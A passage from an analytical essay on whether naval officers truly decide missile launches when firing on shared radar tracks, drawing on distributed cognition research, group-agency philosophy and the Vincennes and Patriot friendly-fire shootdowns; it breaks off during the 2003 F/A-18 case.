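The theory behind the view is distributed cognition, which holds that people and their instruments can together do thinking that no one person does alone. In *Cognition in the Wild*, the cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins (1995) based it on his observations of sailors on the navigation bridge of a US Navy ship. He studied how the crew worked out the ship's position. Nobody on that bridge had to judge whether an aircraft was an enemy, so his findings apply to air defence only where the two jobs are alike.

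### A fix every three minutes

When a large Navy ship enters harbour, up to ten people work together to find its position. *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996) describes how the crew did this aboard the ship that Hutchins called the Palau, usually every three minutes. One sailor stands on each side of the ship with a telescopic sight. At a signal, they take the compass bearings of three landmarks and report them over a phone circuit. A recorder on the bridge writes the bearings in a log and repeats them aloud, and a plotter draws each one as a line on the chart. The three lines cross to form a small triangle, which marks the ship's position.

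Nobody does the whole calculation. The sailors at the sights see the landmarks but don't work on the chart, and the plotter works from the numbers. In *Learning to navigate*, Hutchins (1993) calls such results joint accomplishments that can't be credited to any individual. The sociologist Bruno Latour, who reviewed the book alongside Keller and Bazerman, went further and concluded that thinking is a property of the team, so it makes no sense for any sailor to say "I compute".

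Equipment does part of the work too. A navigator could find the ship's speed by dividing distance by time on paper, but Hutchins, in *Cognition, Distributed*, describes an easier way, a printed sheet with one scale each for distance, time and speed. If the ship has covered 4,000 yards in 7 minutes, the navigator lays a ruler across those two values and reads the speed, about 17 knots, where the ruler crosses the third scale. The sheet replaces division with lining up a ruler rather than making the navigator better at division, and the designer of the scales did the hard part beforehand. A composite track does much the same for an officer, who reads a symbol instead of merging radar data. On this theory, thinking can be spread over time as well as across a room, so the people who wrote the tracking software and the doctrine statements also contribute to it.

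The team was also good at catching its own mistakes. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, watched navigation teams on several ships and found that they made errors at a surprisingly high rate but caught and corrected virtually all of them. To catch a mistake, somebody had to be paying attention, be able to see or hear it, and know roughly what the right answer would look like. It also helped that people thought about the same number differently. The sailor at the sight may treat a bearing as only three digits read from a scale, while the plotter treats it as a direction and sees the triangle on the chart get bigger if one of the three directions is wrong.

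The strongest evidence that a group can do something its members don't comes from a team of sailors who had to find a new way of working after a mechanical failure. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, argues that the sailors adjusted to what seemed to be the demands of their own tasks, and that these adjustments produced a new division of labour before any of them understood it. The new arrangement worked well for calculating a position. But a group that can reach a solution without anyone having thought of it might also launch a missile without anyone having decided to, which standards of human control exist to prevent.

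### A frigate's operations room and a radar aircraft

Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, a group of British researchers and defence engineers, took the theory closer to air defence. Their paper *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* applies it to situation awareness, which roughly means knowing what is going on around you well enough to act. In its opening example, a firefighter's handheld analyser signals that the level of toxic gas has passed a threshold, and the firefighter stops in a doorway. The incident commander sees the firefighter pause, realises there is a risk, and orders the crew back to their vehicles. The firefighter and the commander have different but compatible knowledge. Neither needs to know everything the other knows, as long as each knows enough for their own job and the right signals pass between them.

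Stanton and colleagues then went to HMS Dryad, a Royal Navy training establishment with simulators of a Type 23 frigate's operations room (the British equivalent of a combat information centre). The crews faced threats from aircraft, surface ships and submarines. For the air threat, an observer sat behind the anti-air warfare officer, listened to the radio traffic through the officer's console, and recorded gestures and written notes. For the other two, the observer sat behind the principal warfare officer, who directs the ship's tactics and weapons. The researchers also asked an expert about the decisions, including which piece of information was most important and whether its reliability was ever in doubt.

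They used this to draw a network of 64 "knowledge objects", the things a crew has to know about, such as range, weather and an enemy's intent. Twelve of these had five or more links to others. Five of the twelve mattered for identifying targets and ten for engaging them, so the crew used different knowledge as its task changed. Although the knowledge was spread across the crew, most of the information that sailors shared passed through the two warfare officers.

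The study is good evidence of what a frigate's crew needs to know and how it communicates, but weaker evidence that the different things crew members knew were compatible. The researchers built the network from an expert's answers and an analysis of the tasks. They didn't test what each sailor believed at each moment, or present a crew with a mislabelled airliner to see whether anyone would notice.

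Stewart, Stanton and colleagues (2008), in *Distributed situation awareness in an Airborne Warning and Control System*, used similar methods on the E-3D Sentry, an aircraft that carries a large radar and directs air battles. They collected data during simulated battles, including what crew members said to one another and what they did at critical decision points. Again, who or what held the important knowledge changed between phases. An aircraft like this could be the sensing platform in a networked engagement, but the study covered only the people and equipment aboard one aircraft.

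The view that the crew and its equipment decide together fits a single frigate's operations room better than it fits a network of ships. A naval command team can have 20 or more members and deal with hundreds of spoken messages in one action, but the members share a room. Teams at HMS Dryad sometimes pointed at a screen to clear something up. Crews on two ships can't do that, and may not know whom to ask on the other ship.

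### One track from radar to order

The earlier invented case, in which an airliner has left its airway with a dead transponder, can show what happens to knowledge along a longer chain of people and equipment. Suppose a radar aircraft supplies most of the measurements for the airliner's track. A sailor on the cruiser reads the track out to the tactical action officer, who orders an engagement.

| Handover | What gets through | Who has it then | What drops out |
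|---|---|---|---|
| Radar to processor | range, bearing, height and the lack of an IFF reply | no person yet | anything the radar aircraft's crew has noticed about the contact |
| Processor to display | one symbol with a position, course, speed and label | anyone looking at a console | how far the radars disagreed, and how narrowly the aircraft met each condition |
| Display to spoken report | track number, label, range and heading | the tactical action officer | the earlier flight along the airway, unless the sailor mentions it |
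| Spoken report to order | permission to engage that track number | the sailors who carry out the order | the officer's reasons and doubts |

Someone at a console can still look up much of this, but it isn't passed on with the track. After the fourth handover, the sailors carrying out the order can't tell whether the officer was sure or merely short of time.

Navigation teams drop information too, because a bearing taker reports three digits and not a description of the lighthouse. But the person using the chart can see when bearings disagree, because a bad one produces a large triangle. With a composite track, software reconciles the measurements before an officer sees the result. Some faults remain visible, such as one aircraft appearing as two tracks, but others don't. When sailors plotted air contacts by hand, a search radar's bearings could be off by as much as 3 degrees either way,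 so an aircraft flying straight often zigzagged across the plot. A composite track is far more accurate, but the zigzag showed everyone how rough the data were.

Experience also helped the navigators. They started at the sights and moved up to more complex jobs. Seifert and Hutchins found that a person who received a bad number had therefore usually done the job that produced it, and could guess what had gone wrong. Tactical action officers have no such experience of the work that a tracking algorithm does. Training can teach them the usual faults, but it has to replace what the navigators learned in their earlier jobs.

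Some of the ships had an evaluator, a qualified navigator who took no part in the calculations and watched for errors. Seifert and Hutchins see the captain's role similarly, as monitoring a task rather than doing it. This suggests a more modest job for the authorising officer, who would leave most of the thinking to the rest of the crew and its equipment but try to catch the result if it is wrong. In the invented case, though, the sailor who saw the aircraft on its airway may be aboard the radar aircraft, while the officer who knows that an engagement is imminent is aboard the cruiser. What they know doesn't conflict, but they can't use it to save the airliner unless one of them speaks to the other.

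### Agency shared with machines

Ingvild Bode, co-author of the study of 28 air defence systems, extends the idea from thinking to action. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), she uses "agency" to mean the ability to make choices and act. She argues that when people work with AI, agency becomes distributed. It arises from the interaction between person and machine, so we can't understand it by examining each separately.

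Bode thinks this view goes against how Western militaries usually see the relationship. They treat the machine as a tool under human direction and give people and machines the jobs each does best, so that the machine's strengths make up for human weaknesses. Bode replies that handing a job to the machine also changes the jobs left to people, as when an operator becomes a supervisor.

She places working arrangements along a spectrum, from those that leave more room for human agency to those that leave more for machine agency. Her examples of the latter include air defence crews with only seconds to authorise fire. Networks make the problem worse, because several people and systems interact at once, and each interaction may leave slightly less room for human choice. She also warns that the person at the end of the process may still take the blame.

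Bode writes mainly about AI, which she describes as machines that do more than their programmers put into them. CEC's fixed rules don't fit that description, though her air defence example suggests that her argument also applies to older automation. Her policy brief relies on conceptual argument and other people's research, so it doesn't measure where any particular system falls on the spectrum.

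A single position on the spectrum would reveal little about CEC, because human involvement differs so much between functions. Software locates the aircraft with almost no human involvement, a rule that people wrote determines its label, and an officer permits the launch. Bode recommends that militaries instead map the balance between human and machine across different functions, then ask where a tilt towards the machine is acceptable. She suggests that such a tilt may be less of a problem in processing data than in nominating targets, which for CEC is roughly the distinction between merging measurements and labelling a track hostile.

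The claim that agency lies in the interaction between crew and equipment is harder to turn into a rule, because nobody can train an interaction or give it orders. A navy that accepted the claim would still have to decide which people to train and which of them may veto an engagement.

### From thinking together to deciding together

Even if the crew and its equipment think together, it doesn't follow that they decide together, and some critics would not accept that they think together.

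One objection is that describing the crew and its equipment as thinking adds nothing. Without the language of computation, Hutchins's account of the bridge still describes sailors taking bearings, writing them down and drawing lines. That is a division of labour, which sociologists had studied long before anyone called it cognition. Likewise, "the crew and its equipment decided" may mean only that many people and machines contributed to the shot, which nobody disputes. The objection is a little harsh, because the theory did prompt useful questions about who can see an error, but those questions are about how information moves and can be answered without assuming that the group has a mind.

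The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have a different objection, aimed mainly at claims that a person's mind extends into tools. They argue that a thing can be closely connected to someone's thinking without being part of it. A mathematician may need a pencil to do a sum, but the pencil does no thinking. They also hold that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas marks on paper have only the meaning people give them. The label "unknown assumed enemy" is like those marks, because the officer understands it but the processor that attaches it does not. This objection is a reason not to count the equipment among those who decide, but it doesn't exclude the other sailors, who do have thoughts.

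Hutchins's later work makes it even harder to infer that the group decides. *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition* (Hutchins, 2013) presents distributed cognition as a way of looking at all thinking, rather than a special kind of thinking. Even one person's brain counts as a distributed system, because its thoughts come from interactions among many neurons. Hutchins writes that no experiment could prove or disprove this perspective, since it makes no empirical claims by itself. We therefore can't use it to determine whether the network decided *instead of* the officer. An officer who ignored the display and relied on binoculars would also be an example of distributed cognition.

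Researchers can investigate whether a particular system has a centre, which for Hutchins depends on where information flows most densely. On the simulated frigate, much of it flowed through the warfare officers. That makes them important to the crew's thinking, but it doesn't give them authority to fire. Two people can say "engage" about the same track when only one of them has the authority to order it. Hutchins recognised early on that people in a navigation team "cannot be described entirely in computational terms", because rank and social relations affect who talks to whom. A map of information flow also leaves out who has the authority to fire.

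### When a group is an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit make a better case for group decisions. They hold that a group can be an agent if it forms views about the world, has goals, acts on those goals in light of its views, and keeps both reasonably consistent. They don't think a group's decisions always reduce to those of its members. In an invented example that shows why, three officers agree that their force should fire only if an aircraft is military and heading for the carrier.

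| | Heading for the carrier? | Military? | Fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | yes | yes | yes |
| Officer B | yes | no | no |
| Officer C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If they vote on the two questions and apply their rule to the results, they fire at an aircraft that two of the three would have spared. If they vote directly on firing, they hold fire, although the majority's answers to the two questions imply that they should shoot. The group therefore has to choose a procedure, and that choice can determine the outcome even when nobody changes their mind. CEC doesn't take votes, but an identification rule also tests each condition separately and then combines the results. This may produce a conclusion that no officer looking at the whole track would have reached.

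A network of ships meets some of List and Pettit's criteria for group agency. Its composite tracks provide a consistent picture of the world, and the ships can act on that picture. It is harder to show that the network has goals, because doctrine statements give the software conditions without a purpose, and only people can supply one.

The battle group as a whole, including its commander, staff and crews, is a much better candidate for a single agent. It has aims, revises its plans, and carries on when members leave. It can be an agent even if it is temporary, just as a jury that sits for only a few days can reach a verdict. But if ships joined a network for one afternoon with no common commander or plan, it would be odd to call them one agent, because they would share a tactical picture but no goals. Even an established battle group may be unable to revise a bad rule in the two minutes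 before a shot, and it can be an agent over a whole deployment without having considered the particular aircraft it fires at.

Groups also need a way to mark something as their decision. A company enters a contract when a director with the right authority signs it, not when an accountant finishes the figures, even if the figures settled the matter. The Navy gives a similar role to the captain or the tactical action officer. If "the cruiser decided to fire" is true, it is true because an officer with the authority to speak for the ship gave permission. On this reading, the view that the group decides depends on the officer's authorisation and can't replace it.

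Distributed cognition is still a good account of how a force comes to believe that a track is hostile. An investigator can use it to show that the crucial fact about the airliner was available aboard the radar aircraft and never reached the cruiser. But even with a complete record of who knew what, the investigator would have to read the Navy's orders to find out whose permission the launch required.

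## Whether the authorising officer can check a shared track

The officer who must authorise a launch may be looking at a track to which their own ship's sensors have contributed nothing. The four views differ on the officer's role in checking it. If the firing ship's officers decide, they need some way to tell a sound track from a bad one. If people decided in advance, the officer need only confirm that the track fits the plan. Someone who thinks approval has become nominal expects the officer to have no useful check. Someone who credits the decision to the crew and its equipment together will be satisfied if anybody in the network can catch a mistake.

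Shared radar data help an officer a great deal in checking whether an object exists, where it is and how it is moving, but only a little in checking what it is.

### What merging radar data can settle

A single radar sometimes produces a false track from rough sea, land or jamming. A second radar on another ship views the same spot from a different direction, often at a different frequency, and is unlikely to pick up the same false echo. If both radars have followed the object for a minute, something is almost certainly in the air. But the network also collects every member's false tracks. According to *The Cooperative Engagement Capability*, a rate of false tracks that one ship can tolerate is often too high for a network, so CEC's processors screen the data again.

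Position improves too, because the radars' random errors partly cancel. Four equally good radars with unrelated errors halve the typical error of one.

Five more radars will locate an aircraft more accurately, but they won't show whose it is. A steadier track helps indirectly, since it shows more clearly that an aircraft is climbing or has kept to an airway. Extra IFF queries also help only a little, because a dead transponder won't reply to any ship. If six ships query an aircraft and none gets a reply, a fault in one ship's equipment (like the IFF faults aboard USS Gettysburg in 2024) is a less likely explanation, but the ships still can't tell an enemy from an airliner with no electrical power.

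The limit comes from what CEC shares, and sharing other data could ease it. In *Sensor Netting with Integrated Fire Control* (2002), Grant anticipated radars with fine enough resolution to measure the main structural parts of an aircraft. One such radar might view the aircraft from an unhelpful angle, but several at different angles would be much more likely to identify its type correctly. Grant also wanted to share data from receivers that detect an aircraft's own radar. The receiver that many warships then carried was not accurate enough to match a signal to a track with high confidence in real time. These proposals suggest that APL's engineers regarded identification as a weak point even as CEC passed its trials.

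### Which checks survive below the horizon

The ship's own radar is the best check on a track's position. When the combat system points the radar at a remote track, the system can accept a weaker echo than it would normally need to start a track, because the remote track already gives the approximate position. This makes the test easier to pass than in an unprompted search, but a detection is still separate evidence that something is there.

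The ship can also send its own IFF query and compare the track with a chart of air routes, but both checks can mislead. An encrypted military reply is strong evidence of a friend, but any aircraft can send the ordinary codes that air traffic controllers use. In the Persian Gulf in 1988, civil air routes covered at least half of the navigable waters, and Iranian military aircraft sometimes flew along them, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Whether an aircraft was inside or outside a route was therefore weak evidence of whether it was civil or military.

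People can supply evidence that the track lacks. Someone can call the aircraft by radio, although a pilot who doesn't answer may only be busy or on another frequency. An officer can also ask the sensing platform's crew what they have seen, which allows some of the questioning that isn't possible with a display.

Finally, the officer can call up the CEC display at most consoles and check where the track's data came from. In the 1994 tests, a trail of dots showed each track's past updates, coloured by the unit that had supplied them, so a trail in a single colour would mean that the track rested on one ship's data. Another display plotted the local and remote measurements against the composite estimate, where scattered measurements would mean that the radars disagreed. These displays ran on engineering workstations that the testers had installed, and similar graphics were due on ordinary consoles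 from 1996.

Much of this depends on a line of sight from the firing ship.

| Check | Target above the ship's horizon | Target below it |
|---|---|---|
| Own radar | tests existence and position | usually unavailable |
| Own IFF query | may identify a friend | usually unavailable, though other units' results still arrive |
| Air routes and timetables | weak evidence of identity | the same, but relies on the shared position |
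| Radio call to the aircraft | possible | a closer ship or aircraft must usually make it |
| Voice report from the sensing platform | possible | possible while communications last |
| CEC display | shows sources, history and doctrine | the same, but adds no new measurement |
| Fighter sent to look | possible if one is near | possible if one is near |

The table includes the word "usually" because layers of air near the sea can bend signals past the normal horizon. For a low target out of sight, the officer usually loses the checks that use the ship's own sensors. The remaining checks mostly give another view of the shared data, unless someone elsewhere can look at the aircraft or describe what it did earlier.

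### When a second report adds nothing

Suppose that 10 per cent of tracks of a certain kind are hostile. A source reports that one of them is hostile, and such a report is ten times as likely if the track is hostile as if it isn't. Before the report, the odds that the track is hostile are 1 to 9. The report multiplies them by ten, to 10 to 9, which is a chance of 10 in 19, or about 53 per cent.

A second independent report multiplies the odds by ten again, to 100 to 9, or about 92 per cent. "Independent" means that, whether the aircraft is in fact civil or hostile, a mistake by the first source doesn't make a mistake by the second more likely. If the second source merely repeats the first, it would report "hostile" whether or not the aircraft was, so the odds don't change and the figure stays near 53 per cent.

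Many real cases lie between these two. A second crew may look at its own radar but know that the first crew has already called the aircraft hostile. If its agreement only doubles the odds that the aircraft is hostile, they become 20 to 9, a probability of about 69 per cent.

In early 1994, testers confirmed that five CEC ships off Virginia, in one of the busiest air corridors in the United States, independently built identical pictures of tracks and identities. But the ships were running the same algorithms and identification rules on the same data, so their pictures would match even if a label were wrong. If an officer calls four other captains and hears that their displays all show "unknown assumed enemy", the calls confirm that the network is working, but in the example the chance that the track is hostile is still about 53 per cent.

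The same five displays may still contain five independent measurements of where the aircraft is. An officer has to count the sources for position and identity separately, and coloured dots help only with position. To count the sources for identity, the officer would need to know that the label came from, say, one rule and one missing IFF reply. CEC also passes its tracks to the older data links, so a ship outside the network might receive a composite track over Link 16 and report it back by voice, which would sound like a new source.

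### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civil airfield. Seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

The crew of Vincennes got a lot wrong even though an accurate track of the aircraft was on their own consoles. The track came from the ship's own radar, and CEC was not yet a working system, so the case can't show what happens when a ship fires on remote data.

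Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, and analysts compared the crew's testimony with the magnetic tapes from the ship's combat system.

| | What members of the crew reported or recalled | What the tapes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters | only the code that air traffic control had assigned |
| Altitude shortly before launch | about 7,800 feet and descending | about 12,400 feet and climbing |
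| Speed | about 445 knots | about 380 knots |

The mistaken identity probably began with a real signal from the wrong aircraft. One operator used a separate IFF readout that covered a chosen patch of sky or ground and did not follow a moving track. The operator set it on the airfield as the Airbus left and did not move it for almost 90 seconds. According to the US Department of Defense report, a military aircraft on the ground could have answered the query, and unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried its signal to the ship. The operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screen. Anyone who looked at the screen after that saw the label, with no sign that it was based on one brief reading.

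The false altitude is harder to explain. The information that reached the captain, Will Rogers, was correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The sailor who coordinated the air picture then began to report that it was descending. Three others supported him, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. As in the invented example, the captain may have had only one independent report.

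The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude, which appeared on a small readout at each console. His chief air defence adviser had one of these readouts but did not look at it before passing on the report that the aircraft was descending. The adviser later testified that he had no reason to doubt people he had worked with and found reliable. Another officer noticed the aircraft climbing, stood up and called out that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning, but it did not change the outcome.

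Agreement from outside the ship did little to confirm the track. Rogers's superior in Bahrain approved the engagement without a working data link to verify it. The carrier Forrestal replied by radio that it held the track too, but its radar aircraft had received the track over the data link and never detected the Airbus with its own sensors. Even afterwards, the error reached higher command. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe first told the public the plane had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour. The ship had reported 445 knots, about 512 miles an hour.

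### What USS Sides made of the same aircraft

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had its own radar track of the aircraft. Two of its crew recalled judging that the aircraft was a "Haj" flight, a nickname for the regular Iran Air service. They said they told an officer, but he did not remember hearing it. The captain, David Carlson, judged that the aircraft was not a threat. The US Department of Defense report lists his reasons: how far from his ship it would pass, the F-14's capability against ships, the absence of radar signals from the aircraft, and precedent. He noted that it was at 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane.

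Later accounts put Carlson's judgement more strongly. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* says he thought the track had not behaved like a combat aircraft. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* says he concluded that it was an airliner but did not tell Vincennes. The official report says only "non-threat", a weaker claim, since an F-14 flying past would also be a non-threat. Carlson also had an easier question to answer, because the aircraft was crossing in front of his ship while flying almost straight at Vincennes, and he wasn't in a gun battle.

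Sides was still the closest thing to an independent second opinion that morning. The data link gave Vincennes the track from Sides, but did not convey that the captain of Sides doubted the aircraft was dangerous.

### The track number that changed

Another explanation for the false descent is the reuse of a track number on the data link. Vincennes first gave the Airbus the number 4474. A minute later Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131. The cruiser's computer correctly matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and sent the other ships an instruction to drop 4474. About three minutes after that, the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away.

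According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing and received an accurate answer about the wrong aircraft, which was descending.

The official record supports part of this. It confirms the renumbering and reuse, and shows that an operator on Vincennes called up the distant aircraft under its old number for five seconds. Fogarty still concluded that no "track crossover" had occurred, because the link never attached 4131 to two aircraft at once. That doesn't rule out a question about 4474, and the tapes could not show what Rogers looked up because they did not record actions at his console.

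The timing counts against the account, though. The distant aircraft left the cruiser's system about when the false altitudes began to reach Rogers, or up to a minute earlier, and the sailor reporting the descent was following 4131. Fogarty thought this sailor might have misread the readout, or called out falling ranges that others took for altitudes. Medical experts on stress suggested that, once convinced he was watching an F-14, he had unconsciously fitted the data to an attack. The number change plausibly contributed, but the evidence doesn't establish it as the cause. Retellings also warrant some caution, since a Johns Hopkins APL (2009) notice for a talk by Reuben Pitts, who led the analysis of the Aegis data for the inquiry, described much of what people had said about the incident as incorrect.

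CEC avoids this problem among its own members because their track numbers always match. Ships on the older links may still have to reconcile theirs.

### Checking or trusting

One view is that an officer has really decided only if they have checked the track independently. An officer who can't test what the display shows will approve a bad track as readily as a sound one. Trust may make the approval reasonable, but it doesn't help the officer notice when that trust is misplaced. The shootdown seems to support this view. General George Crist, who reviewed Fogarty's findings, wrote that a quick look at the readout would have shown the altitude increasing.

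The opposing view is that officers have to accept some information unchecked. The officer also takes on trust the ship's own radar and the readout that Crist wanted someone to consult. Crowe argued that nobody can double-check every piece of data in a battle and that commanders must rely on their teams. Durán's argument about reliable algorithms supports the same view.

A poor check can even do harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that software identifies 99 tracks in 100 correctly and an officer's own hurried assessment is right about 80 times in 100, with unrelated errors. An officer who always follows their own assessment will be right only 80 per cent of the time. When the two disagree, the software is right in about 96 cases out of 100, so a disagreement raises the chance that the software is wrong from 1 per cent to about 4. That is a poor reason to overrule the software, but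 it justifies a second look if the target may be an airliner and there is time.

The Vincennes case supports the second answer more than its reputation suggests. Aegis tracked the Airbus accurately, and people made the errors in reading, labelling and reporting the track. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data. But Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner either. Under standing orders, every track that originated in Iran was labelled "unknown assumed enemy", and Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify aircraft types.

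The authorising officer is justified in trusting a shared track only for what the tests measured. CEC has a strong record of showing that an aircraft exists and where it is. *Sensor Netting with Integrated Fire Control* reports that, in a February 2001 trial, a network of 11 units handled 800 to 1,000 tracks during a four-hour stress test. Given that record, the officer can reasonably accept that an aircraft is where the display puts it, even below the horizon. The public results include no comparable figure for hostile labels, so the officer still needs some evidence of identity that doesn't depend on the label, such as a fighter pilot's sighting or the sensing crew's account of where the aircraft came from.

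Better tests could reduce that need. Fogarty recommended that missile exercises include drones that fly like airliners and transmit the proper IFF codes, close to simulated attackers. Aircraft playing the enemy could also imitate commercial flights. If a navy did this often enough, it could tell its officers how many of the tracks labelled hostile in exercises had been simulated airliners.

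## Whether there is time and authority to refuse

Evidence about a track's identity helps only if an officer has time to examine it and the authority to act on it by holding fire. If the firing ship's officers make the decision, they need both in the moments before launch. If people decide in advance, officers need neither at that point, because the crew settled the matter days earlier. Those who think approval is nominal would say that officers have the authority but not the time. If the crew and its equipment decide together, anyone in the network could raise the alarm, but the warning still has to reach someone who can stop the missile.

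### How long a crew has

The height of a lone ship's radar largely determines how much warning the crew gets of a sea-skimming missile. Radar waves bend slightly round the earth, and engineers usually estimate the radar horizon, in kilometres, as

4.12 × (√radar height + √target height)

with both heights in metres. A radar 16 metres above the sea can therefore see a missile flying at 5 metres from 4.12 × (4 + 2.24), or about 26 kilometres. A missile doing 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, covers that distance in 86 seconds. At 800 metres a second it takes 32.

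If a radar aircraft reports the same missile when it is still 150 kilometres from the ship, the crew has 500 seconds against the slower missile and 188 against the faster one. By the same formula, an aircraft above the ship needs to be only about 1,200 metres up to see a missile at that distance.

People can't use all of that time. Say the crew must destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres away, the radar, software and launcher need 10 seconds between them, and the interceptor flies at 1,200 metres a second. Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a master's project at the Naval Postgraduate School, list about that speed for the Navy's Standard Missile 2. In seconds, the budget is roughly:

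| | Ship's radar, slower missile | Ship's radar, faster missile | Aircraft's radar, slower missile | Aircraft's radar, faster missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until the missile reaches the ship | 86 | 32 | 500 | 188 |
| Less the last 5 km | 17 | 6 | 17 | 6 |
| Less the interceptor's flight | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Less radar, software and launcher | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Left for people (about) | 55 | 12 | 470 | 170 |

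A crew has less time to decide if it wants the chance of a second shot. If it takes 5 seconds to see that the first interceptor has missed, the crew must decide within about 43 seconds against the slower missile, instead of 55. Against the faster missile, a crew with only the ship's radar couldn't fit in both shots even if it spent no time deciding.

The aircraft's report adds minutes, but the ship's own radar can't see the target for most of that time. The slower missile takes 414 seconds to reach the ship's horizon. An officer who waits for the ship's radar to confirm the track loses nearly all the added time and has only the original 55 seconds left, or a few more because the crew is ready and the radar is already pointing the right way. Waiting may be reasonable against the slower missile, but it leaves about 12 seconds against the faster one. The officer would usually do better to use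 the extra minutes for checks that don't need the ship's radar, such as calling the radar aircraft's crew.

Very fast targets cancel any gain in decision time. Jones and colleagues estimate that a ship whose Aegis radar detects a Chinese DF-17 hypersonic missile at 310 kilometres has about a minute and a half to respond. They count 17 steps in an engagement that need a decision, which leaves about 5 seconds for each if one person takes them in sequence. They model this engagement as fully automatic, and leave the decisions to people only in their easiest case, a drone that takes almost an hour to arrive. They calculate these times by dividing published ranges by published speeds, and leave the question of how long people actually take to future work.

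### When silence counts as a decision

Lack of time is the usual argument for command by negation. In the US Navy, this means that the admiral in charge of a group hands air defence to a subordinate, who acts without waiting for permission and keeps the admiral informed. The admiral intervenes only to forbid something. Young uses the same phrase for her fully automated modes, in which software does the subordinate's job.

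When the admiral stays silent, the judgement of an officer who has considered the target stands, whereas an operator who stays silent lets a calculation stand. If the operator was busy with something else, nobody has judged that target.

As with a captain's veto, silence can still be a decision if the operator knows about the launch, has had time to consider it, and has a working way to stop it. For example, if a failed radio prevents an admiral from stopping a launch, the admiral's silence is not a decision to allow it.

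The US Army's Patriot, a land-based air defence system, needs an operator's approval for each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator objects. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan write in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that an operator has about 15 seconds to object, which they consider too short to sort out a false track or to check by other means whether an aircraft is friendly.

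An operator who first notices the track when the 15-second veto period begins surely can't make a good decision in that time, but one who had already watched it for five minutes could. So what the operator was doing before the veto period matters more than how long the period lasts.

Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, he reports that one of the contractor's engineers told him they had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, an anti-missile system of the early 1970s. Safeguard was meant for the first minutes of a nuclear war, at the edge of space, where there were no airliners to hit. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace, and in automatic mode its operators had few points at which they could influence an engagement under way.

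### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

Late on 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. An IFF (identification friend or foe) query got no answer, and the crew fired after having about a minute to decide.

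The software had classified the aircraft by its flight profile and its missing IFF reply. Its criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might fire. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery's interrogator for encrypted IFF was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture and could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

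This crew had the authority to hold fire, since the rules allowed a shot in self-defence, and they had more time than many ships would. But they lacked a reason to doubt the symbol. The Ministry of Defence found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that this crew's training had not focused on identifying false alarms. They were also watching up to 50 tracks, FlightGlobal reported, and their battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before, which would not have made them more sceptical.

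The British board of inquiry thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A short wait might therefore have been enough, even if the crew hadn't worked out for themselves that the missile symbol was wrong. But if the symbol had been right, an incoming missile could have killed them while they waited.

US investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Accounts differ on how automatic the shot was. Cummings and colleagues associate the Patriot's friendly-fire incidents with the automatic mode. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write in the Georgetown University study *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that in some of these incidents a person confirmed the engagement in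 semi-automatic mode. The British account, in which the crew decided to fire at a missile that wasn't there and then launched, fits the semi-automatic mode better.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, the batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone returned it to ready.

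On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying over central Iraq on their way back to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises US Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to a command centre, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading towards the battery. Each report made everyone more confident in the others. According to the Post, the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

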